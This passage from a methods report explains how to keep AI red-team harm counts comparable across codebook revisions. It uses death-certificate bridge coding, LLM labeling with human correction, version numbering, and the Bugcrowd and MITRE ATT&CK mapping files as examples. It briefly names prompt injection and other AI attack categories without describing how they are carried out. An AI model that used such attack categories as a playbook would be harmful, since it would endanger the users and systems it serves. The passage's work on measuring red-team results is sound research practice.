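The 25 recoded attempts all came from the old hate code, so they can also reveal only which attempts left that code, not whether any moved into it from other codes. In the full recode none moved in, but a team that samples only old hate attempts can't know that.

A sample drawn only from a category's old cases can give a misleading conversion ratio, as happens with septicemia. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* (Richardson, 2006) used the fuller 1996 file, with 2,296,922 deaths coded under both revisions. ICD-9 assigned 21,336 deaths to septicemia. ICD-10 kept 20,074 of these there, moved the other 1,262 out, and brought in 5,316 from other categories. The full ratio is therefore (20,074 + 5,316) / 21,336 = 1.19, an increase of 19%. Someone who recoded only the ICD-9 septicemia deaths would get 20,074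 / 21,336 = 0.94 and wrongly conclude that the new revision lowered the count by 6%.

A sample that covers every old code can still draw more heavily from some codes than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Pinterest samples risky and widely seen content more heavily, then weights each item by one over its chance of selection so that the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate. A minimum sampling weight gives every item some chance of selection.

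The red team could recode 25 of the 50 hate attempts, each with a weight of 2, and 30 of the other 150, each with a weight of 5. Each of those 30 that was recoded as hate would add 5 to the estimate. Even if none were, as many as 12 of the 120 unread attempts could plausibly belong under hate. That uncertainty is larger than the uncertainty from the hate sample. To rule out four or more such attempts with 95% confidence, the team would have to read about 80 of the 150. With only 200 attempts, it may as well recode them all. Bridge coding saves much more work in a collection of tens of thousands.

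### When the ratio no longer fits

Multiplying a count by a ratio assumes that the codebook change affects the new data in the same proportion as the data used to calculate the ratio. For "hate", it assumes that personal insults make up about a fifth of the old category in the new data. That proportion may not hold, because other testers may have different habits and a different model may fail on different requests. The first two rows of this table count attempts, and the last two count only successful attempts.

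| Data | Attacks on a group | Personal insults | Old count | True new count | Converted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, attempts | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 50 × 0.8 = 40 |
| Another organization, attempts | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 50 × 0.8 = 40 |
| First round, successes | 12 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 |
| New model, same prompts, successes | 12 | 2 | 14 | 12 | 14 × 0.6 = 8.4 |

The other organization's testers mostly tried to elicit personal insults, so the borrowed ratio gives twice the true count. In the last row, the new model has learned to refuse requests for insults but produces as many attacks on groups as before. The converted count suggests that these attacks fell by 30%. The table also shows that successful attempts need their own ratio, because insults succeeded more often than other attempts.

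The mix of causes can also change over time within one country's death records. Between 1996 and 1998, Alzheimer's deaths under ICD-9 rose by about 6%, while presenile dementia deaths rose by 32%. Because ICD-10 counts nearly all presenile dementia deaths as Alzheimer's, Anderson and colleagues estimated that a ratio from 1998 data would be at least 1.69, compared with 1.55 in 1996. For 1999 it might have been 1.8 or 1.9. Doctors also reported end-stage renal disease more often after 1996, and the ratio for renal failure probably rose from 1.29 to about 1.4. The CDC page warns against applying the national ratios to groups by age, race or sex, because their mix of causes may differ from the national one.

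A red team can test whether the conversion ratio holds across rounds by bridge coding two samples, one from the last round that used the old version and one from the first round that used the new one. If the two ratios differ by more than sampling error, a single ratio won't work for both rounds. Another organization would need to code a sample of its own attempts to find its own ratio.

### Comparisons between groups

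Richardson asked what happens to relative risk when researchers skip conversion and use the code in force when each person died. Relative risk is the risk in one group, such as workers exposed to a chemical, divided by the risk in another, such as unexposed workers. If the exposed workers mostly died earlier, more of their deaths have ICD-9 codes.

The bias depends on sensitivity, the share of a category's ICD-10 deaths that ICD-9 also put there. For renal failure, sensitivity was 0.72. Let P₁ be the share of exposed workers' deaths coded under ICD-9, P₀ the same share for unexposed workers, and Se the sensitivity. When few outside deaths enter the category under ICD-9, the observed relative risk is approximately the true one multiplied by

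(1 − P₁(1 − Se)) / (1 − P₀(1 − Se)).

Suppose the true relative risk of renal failure is 2. If all the exposed deaths have ICD-9 codes and all the unexposed deaths have ICD-10 codes, researchers will observe a relative risk of 1.44. In the reverse case they will observe 2.78. If the two groups have the same mix of codes, the bias nearly cancels out. Across all possible mixes, Richardson found that the observed relative risk ranged from 0.72 to 1.39 times the true one for renal failure and from 0.82 to 1.22 times for essential hypertension, but only from 0.98 to 1.00 times for lung cancer.

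If a red team codes half of each model's attempts under each codebook version, most of the effect of the revision will cancel in a comparison of two models, provided the mix of attempts within each code is similar for both.

The approximation doesn't work for a code that was once much broader. ICD-9 put under pneumonia 97% of the deaths that ICD-10 puts there, which suggests a bias of no more than about 3%. But ICD-9 also put 26,615 other deaths there, so its pneumonia total was 44% higher than ICD-10's. The narrowed hate code has the same problem, because version 1 included every attempt that version 2 codes as hate, plus 10 others. An analyst then has to use Richardson's full equations, which also count the cases that only the older version puts under the code.

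For categories that match poorly, Richardson recommends recoding everyone's cause of death under one revision. But researchers often get only the codes from the national death index, so they would have to collect the death certificates themselves. A red team that kept its labels but deleted its transcripts is worse off, because it can't recover the text it would need to recode.

### If nobody coded anything twice

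The Netherlands switched to ICD-10 in 1996 without coding any deaths under both revisions. van der Stegen, Koren and colleagues (2014), in *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes*, estimated the break from the annual figures alone. They modeled each cause's share of all deaths as

share = trend + yearly fluctuation + jump,

where the jump applies only from the year of the change. The comparability ratio is then (trend + jump) / trend. If fraud's share of attempts held steady at about 10% for many rounds and at about 15% after a revision, the jump would be 5 points and the ratio 1.5.

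In the model, the jumps for all causes must also add up to zero, because a new classification doesn't change the total number of deaths. Without that rule, the estimates added 1,153 deaths to Italy's total and 516 to the Netherlands'. For a red team, the rule makes sense only if each attempt has one label.

Canada and Italy had coded deaths twice, so van der Stegen and colleagues could check their time-series method there. The two methods mostly agreed on whether a count had risen or fallen, but the time-series ratios were usually further from 1. The methods disagreed for three groups of causes in each country, always where the ratio was close to 1. The team suggests that bridge coding may have missed some of the effect because it left out difficult records.

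This method cannot distinguish a coding change from a sudden real change in the same year. That is a particular problem for red teams, because they often revise a codebook when a new model arrives, and the method would then attribute the model's improvement to the codebook. The method also needs a long series of counts before and after the revision, which few red teams have, and its corrections hold for only a few years on either side. It cannot show which categories attempts moved to when they left another. Coding even a small sample under both versions would give the team some of that information.

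### Recoding everything with a language model

One person spending three minutes on each transcript would need about a working year to recode the 38,961 attempts in Anthropic's 2022 collection. Dobi and colleagues report that labeling with a language model at Pinterest cost less than a tenth as much as human review and took about a fifteenth of the time.

The model's labels will contain errors, so the team also needs people to code a random sample under the new version. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares three ways of using the two sets of labels. Using only the human labels gives an unbiased estimate, but the small sample makes it imprecise. Using only the model's labels covers every item, but the estimate may be biased. Combined methods use the human labels to estimate the model's errors and correct for them. One of these methods works even if the model's labels are badly biased,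 provided the researchers know each item's chance of getting a human label and no chance is close to zero.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for such corrections. One family, called prediction-powered inference, adds the average error in the human-coded sample to the model's result. In an invented example, a model recodes 10,000 attempts and puts 640 under hate. People code a random 500 of them:

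| | Attempts in the sample |
|---|---|
| Hate according to both | 21 |
| Hate according to the model only | 9 |
| Hate according to people only | 4 |
| Hate according to neither | 466 |

The model labeled 30 attempts in the sample as hate and people labeled 25, so the model overcounts by 5 in 500, or 1 percentage point. The corrected share is 6.4% − 1% = 5.4%, or 540 attempts. From the human labels alone, the team would estimate 500.

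The standard error is about 72 attempts for the corrected figure and 97 for the sample alone. The model's labels therefore make the estimate more precise, and would help more if the model agreed with people more often. The team could still miss a moderate change between rounds, because the small human-labeled sample leaves uncertainty even after the correction removes bias.

It matters that the sample is random. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, had GPT-4o apply six codes to 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation evaluated software projects. They first tested it on 120 emails chosen to contain many examples of each code, and it did well, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 1.00 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a coder misses cases or labels too many). They then ran it on the whole collection and checked 60 of its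 positive labels for each code. The share that were wrong ranged from 8% for the best code to more than half for the worst. If the codes had been harm categories, the count for the worst one could have been about twice the true number, depending on how many real cases the model missed.

Dunivin and colleagues added a second step, in which the model reread each email it had labeled positive, along with its original reason, and could withdraw the label. The instructions listed the kinds of mistakes people had found in the first batch. F1 rose by 0.04 to 0.25 for the four codes that went through this step, and the weakest results improved most. One code's F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79.

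The second step added little work because the model reread only its positive labels, about 15% of the total. But this step can only lower a count, because it doesn't recover attempts the model missed the first time, so a team should also check a sample of the negative labels. For rare codes, Dunivin and colleagues combined two sources. A random sample of 150 emails showed how common each code was, and the checked positives gave a better estimate of how many positive labels were right. They used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and current models probably make fewer mistakes.

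Their checks also led the researchers to change the codebook. Many of the wrong labels were on emails that debated whether a criterion should count but didn't use it to judge a project. The original rules were unclear about such emails, so the researchers tightened the rules and corrected some of the human labels. A red team that changed its codebook this way halfway through a recode would create another version and need to apply it to both rounds.

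False positives distort counts most in rare categories. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of cases and a model that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 10,000 attempts, there would be about 10 real cases and 10 false ones, so the count would be about twice the true figure even though the model was almost always right. Missing a tenth of the real cases would lower the count by only one. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives. It normally reports the uncorrected figure, and applies the correction for judge error described earlier once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. It estimates the error rates from items sampled in the same way as the rest, because a convenient test set could give the wrong rates.

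If people coded the second round and a language model recodes only the first, the coder changes along with the codebook. The team can avoid this by having the model label both rounds under version 2 and having people check a random sample from each.

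## Version records and documentation

In the earlier example, the hate count seemed to fall from 50 to 44, but recoding under version 2 reduced the first figure to 40. Readers can't make that correction from the published counts alone. They also need the codebook's history, which the team has to record as it makes the changes.

### The parts of a codebook entry

Many qualitative researchers follow a format for codebook entries that Kathleen MacQueen and colleagues published in 1998. The interview study *The Impact of Cybervictimization on the Self-Management of Chronic Conditions* used it, with a label, a short definition, a full definition, rules for when to use the code and when not to, and an example from the data. In this format, with an ID added, version 2 of the hate code might look like this:

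| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | H-04 |
| Label | Hate |
| Short definition | Attacks on people as members of a group |
| Full definition | The tester tries to get text that demeans or threatens people because of a trait they share, such as religion, nationality or disability. |
| Use when | The text attacks one person, but for such a trait. |
| Do not use when | The insult is purely personal, such as a joke about a colleague's cooking. Use "Other". |
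| Example | A tester asks for a poem about why people from a neighbouring country can't be trusted. |

Some teams' codebooks record less. *Team-Based Analysis of Large-Scale Qualitative Data*, a tutorial on coding answers to a text-message poll, describes codebooks with codes, definitions and examples. Leaving out the rule on when not to use a code does the most damage to counts, because that rule settles the borderline cases. In the hate example, it changes how 10 of 50 attempts are coded.

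Giving each code an ID lets a team rename the code without losing track of it, as long as the team never reuses an old ID for a new code. Meta reused one in Llama Guard when it changed S9 from hate to weapons.

Even a full entry does not settle every case. The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) call it essential to record coding decisions and make them easy to find, including decisions about new situations, difficult cases and categories that users have interpreted differently. A red team could list these decisions under each code.

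A version record could also note what a coder needs to know to apply each criterion. Wan and colleagues found that applying a written criterion depends on what the annotator can check. An annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of a country they don't know.

### Version numbers for counts

Virginia Tech's *Codebook & Team Coding*, the lab lesson cited earlier, tells teams to raise the version number and log every change whenever they revise the codebook. In practice, teams may number only the main stages. For *Local professionals' perceptions of health assets in a low-SES Dutch neighbourhood*, researchers refined their codebook after coding one interview and again after coding five, and they describe a version 1.0 and a final version 2.0. This record is enough for a study of what people think, but if the results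 were counts, a reader would also need to know which wording applied to the second interview.

Software developers often use semantic versioning, which has three numbers, as in 2.1.3. The first rises when an update breaks programs that relied on the old version, the second when the developers add something compatible, and the third when they fix a fault. A codebook can use the same format if the team defines a break by its effect on old counts:

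| Number that rises | What happens to old counts | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Third (2.0.0 to 2.0.1) | They stay as they are. | Rename a code, or correct a spelling |
| Second (2.0.1 to 2.1.0) | The team can convert them without rereading. | Merge codes, move a code, or delete one whose attempts all go to the same place |
| First (2.1.0 to 3.0.0) | Someone has to read attempts again. | Add, split or redefine a code, or delete one whose attempts go to several places |

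Adding a code belongs in the last row because it changes the counts for existing codes. With a new code for drugs, some attempts that would have been coded as "other", and possibly some that would have received related codes, are counted under drugs instead. Software developers usually treat an addition as harmless because a program that never uses the new feature works as before.

If attempts can have several labels, the team has to recount merged codes from its stored labels, but it doesn't have to reread the attempts. Before renaming a code, the team should run any language-model coder on some old attempts under both names to check that the new name doesn't change the labels.

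The UN guidelines are looser about changes to explanatory notes and to the text on what a category includes and excludes, which don't necessarily lead to a new version. They call for one when the scope, concepts or structure change, when categories are added or removed, or when a definition or label changes. A team could therefore narrow "hate" with a single line of exclusion text and keep the old version number. A red team would do better to treat any such edit as a redefinition unless it has recoded enough attempts to show that the edit makes no difference.

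The coder needs a version number separate from the codebook's. Replacing the language model that does the coding can change the counts while the codebook stays at version 2.0.0, and with a single number for both, readers couldn't tell which one had changed.

### One change-log entry

A change log lists every revision in order of date. The entry for the narrowed hate code could look like this, with the figures from the earlier example and invented details elsewhere:

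| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | H-04, Hate |
| Version and date | 1.0.0 to 2.0.0, 4 May |
| Operation | Redefinition (narrower) |
| Old text | Text that insults, demeans or threatens a person or group. |
| New text | Text that demeans or threatens people because of a trait they share. Purely personal insults go under "Other". |
| Reason | Personal insults and attacks on groups need different safeguards, and the old count mixed them. |
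| Memo | 2 May, on ten insults with no link to any group |
| Attempts recoded | All 200 from the first round, by the same coder |
| Result | 40 kept the code, 10 moved to "Other", none came in |
| Comparability ratio | 40/50 = 0.80 for all attempts, 12/20 = 0.60 for successful ones |

The log should include both the result and the ratio, because a ratio of 0.80 would also come from 15 attempts leaving the code and 5 entering it, which would be a different kind of change.

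The entry should give the old and new definitions in full. If it only recorded that the team had "clarified the definition of hate", a reader couldn't tell whether the category had become wider or narrower. Recording the reason for the change helps with the next revision. If the company later handles all insults with one safeguard, the team will know that the main argument for separating them no longer applies.

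### Bugcrowd's file of withdrawn entries

A log gives the reason for each change, but converting thousands of old labels also requires a machine-readable mapping table. Bugcrowd, which runs programs for outside researchers to report security flaws, maintains one for its own categories. Its *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* gives many kinds of flaw a priority from P1 (most urgent) to P5. In December 2023, version 1.12 added an AI section with entries for prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that a model follows), unsafe handling of a model's output, poisoned training data and excessive permissions. Version 1.14 added eight kinds of bias in July 2024.

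When a change breaks an old entry, contributors should, under Bugcrowd's rules, add the withdrawn ID to a mapping file, along with its replacement and the version in which the replacement took effect. Software can then match a years-old report to its current category, even if the replacement has itself been replaced.

The format allows each old entry only one replacement per version, which works for entries that are renamed, moved or merged, but not for those that are split. In 2018, for example, Bugcrowd split its entry for subdomain takeover, in which an attacker gains control of part of a website's address, into a basic entry and a high-impact one. Someone has to read each old report to tell which of the two it belongs to.

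Bugcrowd undid that split in October 2024. It removed the high-impact entry, which had priority P2, and dropped the word "basic" from the other, which stayed at P3. A company that counted its P2 reports before and after could see a fall caused only by the change in taxonomy. The change came in release 1.14.2. Bugcrowd follows semantic versioning, in which a rise in the third number normally suggests a small fix.

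The log can also obscure a link between two entries. Bugcrowd's instructions include a format for recording that an entry has moved, but the version 1.14 log lists "Privilege Escalation" as removed from one parent category and, separately, as added to another. A reader has to notice both lines to suspect a move.

Keeping the mapping file complete takes continuing work. Bugcrowd's repository tests the file automatically, but the March 2025 release still had to add missing entries. Later releases made larger changes. Bugcrowd's *VRT Update (1.17)* describes a new top-level category for cloud security and a reorganization of the server categories, but again only the second part of the version number increased. For someone who uses the taxonomy to count flaws, many of these releases would justify increasing the first part.

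### The ATT&CK crosswalk

ATT&CK is a catalogue of the techniques that computer attackers use, published by the US nonprofit MITRE. In 2020 MITRE reorganized it by grouping narrower sub-techniques under the main techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2020) for July, the number of techniques fell from 266 to 156, and there were 272 new sub-techniques. A count of techniques alone would show a 41% drop, although the catalogue now had a total of 428 entries.

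MITRE documented the change by releasing a trial version about three months ahead, keeping the old catalogue online, and giving a reason for each new entry. Many of the reasons are short, such as that MITRE had split the behaviour from a broader technique. Some record more than one change to an entry. For instance, MITRE made "API Hooking" a sub-technique, renamed it and narrowed it, explaining that it had based the new scope on the available examples.

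MITRE's *Updates* (2020) for March describe how it handled the examples under withdrawn techniques. MITRE split "Scripting" into entries for three scripting languages and reassigned the existing examples to them. The equivalent in red teaming is recoding the attempts in a codebook category after splitting it.

MITRE published a crosswalk, a machine-readable file that links old techniques to new ones. A short script in *Making the new sub-technique JSON a little more readable for me* (mgraeber-rc, 2020) turns it into a list with an old ID, a new ID and an explanation on each line. The script takes only the first new ID for each old one. This is fine for a quick look, but using it to convert counts would assign all of a split technique's counts to only one of its successors.

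In *Remapping Red Canary with ATT&CK sub-techniques*, Donohue, Nickels and Graeber describe how the security company Red Canary used the crosswalk. The company had more than 1,000 detection rules and hundreds of tests, all labeled with ATT&CK techniques. A script updated the labels where one old technique matched one new one. Where a technique had several sub-techniques, staff had to read each test and choose one. They then reviewed everything by hand, including the labels the script had changed, and found duplicates and inconsistent labels.

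Red Canary divided this work among many people to save time, and acknowledged that this might have made the labels less consistent. It advised anyone who does the same to write a style guide and add a second review. It had no plans to convert material it had already published, and warned that some of its content would refer to the old catalogue and some to the new. The crosswalk helped the company maintain its own tools, but readers comparing its older and newer publications had to do the conversion themselves.

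### Correspondence tables in official statistics

The UN guidelines require a mapping table, which they call a correspondence, between two versions of an international classification, but they add that a classification can be an international standard without one. Relationships in the table can be one to one, one to many, many to one, or many to many. A category with no match can go under "no equivalent category".

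Eurostat's *Correspondence table* (2021) describes such a table as showing where the categories of one classification appear in another, and "to what extent". For counts, the extent matters as much as the link. Here is part of a mapping table for the earlier revision:

| Version 1 | Version 2 | Relationship | Share of the old code | How the team knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | Fraud | Many to one | 1.0 | From the definitions |
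| Impersonation | Fraud | Many to one | 1.0 | From the definitions |
| Hate | Hate | Many to many | 0.8 | Recoded 50 attempts |
| Hate | Other | Many to many | 0.2 | Recoded 50 attempts |
| Other | Drugs | Many to many | 0.4 | Recoded 50 attempts |

The last column contains a warning that the shares found by recoding may not carry over to other data. Neither Bugcrowd's file nor the list the script makes from the ATT&CK crosswalk includes shares, so neither would be enough to convert a harm count after a split.

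### What to store with each attempt

A mapping table is of little use if nobody knows which version produced a label. Each attempt therefore needs its own record:

| What to store | What the team can do with it later |
|---|---|
| The full, unedited transcript | Recode the attempt under any later codebook |
| Round, target model and its settings | Check whether the model or its set-up changed |
| Numbers for the tester and the campaign | Find one person's repeated template |
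| Each label, with the code's ID and the codebook version | Count labels from one version only |
| The coder: a person, or a model's exact version, settings and prompt | Repeat the coding, or find the labels to redo |
| The judge's rating, with its version, prompt and cutoff | Recalculate the success rate with another cutoff |

When the team recodes an attempt, it should keep the old label and add the new one beside it. The team needs the old labels to calculate a ratio. It also needs the version numbers, because without them it may count both sets of labels, as the FBI's website did with the two definitions of rape.

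A version record needs to include the judge model's full prompt, because the model's name doesn't determine how it judges. Wan and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as one of their eight evaluators, but left out the list of hazard categories that Meta's official prompt contains. Someone who knew only the model's name would probably assume the official prompt and might get different results. They disclosed the omission and recommended that other researchers report the judge's prompt, model version and cutoff.

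Some software already stores much of this. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated platform that records the attacking prompt, the reply, the scores, the timing and the identity of the models. The platform links each finding to the whole conversation and tags it with categories from outside lists, including those of the US standards agency NIST and the security nonprofit OWASP. The fields described for a finding don't include the version of those lists, so if one of the organizations redefined a category, old and new findings could carry the same tag with different meanings.

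### What organizations can't share

Few developers could publish all these records. Transcripts may contain private details, such as the addresses that some testers tried to extract in 2022. If a tester succeeded in eliciting information about weapons, the transcript may contain working instructions. Any transcript could also reveal an unreleased model or a customer's hidden system instructions.

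The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) explains that the law also restricts companies from generating, possessing or evaluating child sexual abuse material, even for testing. Testers may have to use lawful scenarios that resemble the real harm, and companies must report any illegal material that comes up. Microsoft keeps such material out of its ordinary process for AI flaws and sends people who find it to other reporting channels. A team may therefore have no transcript to recode in this category, so it should settle its codes before testing starts and record the narrowest label it can.

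*Organization Matters* draws on earlier research to argue that reputational risk gives organizations strong reasons not to disclose what red teams find. It also cites evidence that reorganizing teams disrupts their institutional memory. Written records are therefore useful inside a company even if it never shares them.

Much of the documentation contains no harmful text, so a developer can usually publish its definitions, change log, mapping table and ratios while keeping every transcript private. Readers would then have to trust the recoding, unless the developer let an outside reviewer recode a random sample on its premises.

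Definitions published without a version number are less helpful. Microsoft lists 11 categories of harmful AI content and says they may change, but the page has no version number or date. Its definition of hate speech includes inciting violence, which is also a separate category. If Microsoft later removed this overlap by taking incitement out of hate speech, someone comparing reports from before and after would need a saved copy of the old page to notice the change.

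### Reporting standards in 2025 and 2026

The Technology Coalition's guidance of July 2026 recommends publishing results with context, which may include material changes to the method, the coverage, the collection of test scenarios or the ability to detect harm. A revised codebook would count as a change of method, but the guidance does not mention codebooks or their versions.

It does tell readers to treat missing context as a limit on what the results can support, and notes that a change in the number of failures means little unless the testing was comparable. The coalition represents technology companies, which benefit when readers don't take high failure counts as proof of danger. The point is still correct, and applies equally to a low count that a company presents as good news.

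Two relevant international standards were under development in January 2026, according to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026). DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, gives April 2025 as the start of work on the first, ISO/IEC 42119-7, a technical specification for AI red teaming. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, from the Serbian standards body, lists terminology, risks, attack methods and test planning within its scope. The second covers systems that answer text prompts with text, and BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* includes best practices for documentation in its scope. These scopes are too general to show whether either standard will require a codebook version, although the part on documentation would be a natural place for such a requirement.

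*STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a standard for AI developers' published model reports and includes a three-page template. The standard covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected decisions. Its first version deals with benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, so it isn't a standard for counting harms in open-ended red teaming.

Evidence that such records improve comparisons is hard to find. Bugcrowd, MITRE and the UN show that large organizations can maintain version histories and mapping tables, but none of the documents described here measures whether users then make fewer mistakes. Red Canary's account covers one company's experience with labels for detection rules. Researchers could test whether the records help by showing analysts two harm tables, giving only half the analysts the change log, and asking them all whether the harm had become more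 common. They could also ask a second team to reconstruct old counts from the records alone, then compare the results with the original counts.

### What a harm table should state

Until there is better evidence, the case for each item below rests on an error that it would prevent:

| A published table should state | Error this prevents |
|---|---|
| The codebook version, with a link to its definitions and change log | Taking a redefinition for a change in harm |
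| Earlier counts recoded under the current version, or a ratio with its margin of error | Comparing 50 with 44 when the right comparison is 40 with 44 |
| The number of attempts and campaigns, and how many labels each attempt can have | Taking more testing or more labels for more harm |
| The size of "other", and a blank for any harm the codebook did not cover | Reading an unmeasured harm as zero |
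| The coder and judge, with versions, prompts, cutoff and error rates | Taking a stricter judge for a worse model |
| The target model, its settings and the testers' instructions | Taking a harder test or a different set-up for a less safe model |

Most of this fits in a note under the table or on a linked page, and the count itself takes only a little more space than usual. For the second round of the example, the row could read: "Hate (codebook 2.0.0): 44 of 200 attempts. First round: 40 of 200 after recoding, 50 as first published."
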